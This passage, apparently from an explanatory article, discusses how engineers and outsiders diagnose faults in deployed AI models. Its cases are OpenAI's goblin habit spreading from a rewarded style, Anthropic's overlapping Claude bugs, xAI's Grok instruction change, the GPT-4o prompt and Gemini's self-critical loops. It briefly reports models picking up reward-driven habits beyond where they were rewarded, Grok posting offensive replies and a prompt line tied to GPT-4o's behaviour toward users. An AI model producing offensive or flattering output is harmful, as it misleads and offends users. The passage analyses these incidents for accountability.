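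The Nerdy setting adds its own text to the system prompt, but that text could not explain every mention of goblins, because a third of them appeared in answers to users who had not chosen the setting. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the answers with creature words. During training, mentions of goblins also increased at almost the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The habit had apparently spread from the Nerdy setting, where OpenAI rewarded it, to the model's other answers.

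By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had developed the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning goblins and published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare Codex's output with and without it.

### Overlapping and hidden faults

The six checks work best when only one thing is wrong. Suppose two independent faults each ruin 10 percent of answers, and together ruin 19 percent. Repairing one brings the total down to 10 percent, but customers keep complaining, so the engineer may decide that the repair did nothing and undo it. Judging each repair on requests that only the repaired fault could have affected is safer. For example, in late August 2025, Haiku 3.5 had the compiler bug but neither of the other two bugs affecting Claude.

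Anthropic investigated Claude Code and found that three changes had affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also hid the caching bug, so a passing test didn't rule it out.

A workaround can also hide a fault, as Anthropic's did with the compiler bug until a new repair replaced it. The deployment log and the rollback then both point to the repair, because the trouble starts when engineers deploy it and stops when they remove it. The repair did trigger the trouble, but its code may be correct, and the underlying fault can remain for years if nobody looks further.

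### What outsiders can verify

The company normally holds the deployment log, the saved requests and the old versions of the software. Outsiders can test only whether its explanation fits what users saw, and a more specific explanation gives them more to test.

xAI's was fairly specific. If the old instructions took effect at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, Grok's public replies should have changed then. A batch of similar replies from 5 or 6 July would count against this account and in favor of the deliberate change over the holiday weekend. But xAI was deleting the offensive posts, so anyone checking would have to rely on screenshots and archived copies.

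For GPT-4o, outsiders could help rule out the line about the user's vibe as the cause because people had already extracted ChatGPT's earlier prompts. Willison wished that OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, so that nobody would need to extract them. Publication would help, but it has limits. Grok's instructions were publicly available in early July 2025, and a published prompt doesn't include what other code adds to it when the service runs.

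Outsiders can test almost nothing in Google's one-sentence explanation, which omits when the bug began, which versions of Gemini had it, and what was looping. Soligo and colleagues' results don't directly contradict the explanation, because Gemini could have had both a looping bug and a trained tendency toward self-criticism. Public records don't resolve the question either. The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 1173* describes the responses as "Attributed to Bug", which accurately reports what Google said but doesn't confirm it.

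Outsiders can diagnose a fault much better when the faulty code is public. The Codex program is open source, so Fitch could trace the slow tools to a single change, write a test that reproduced the fault, and measure its effect. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day and thanked Fitch in the release notes. If the fault had been in the private software between that program and the weights, an outsider could have observed only that Codex was slow.
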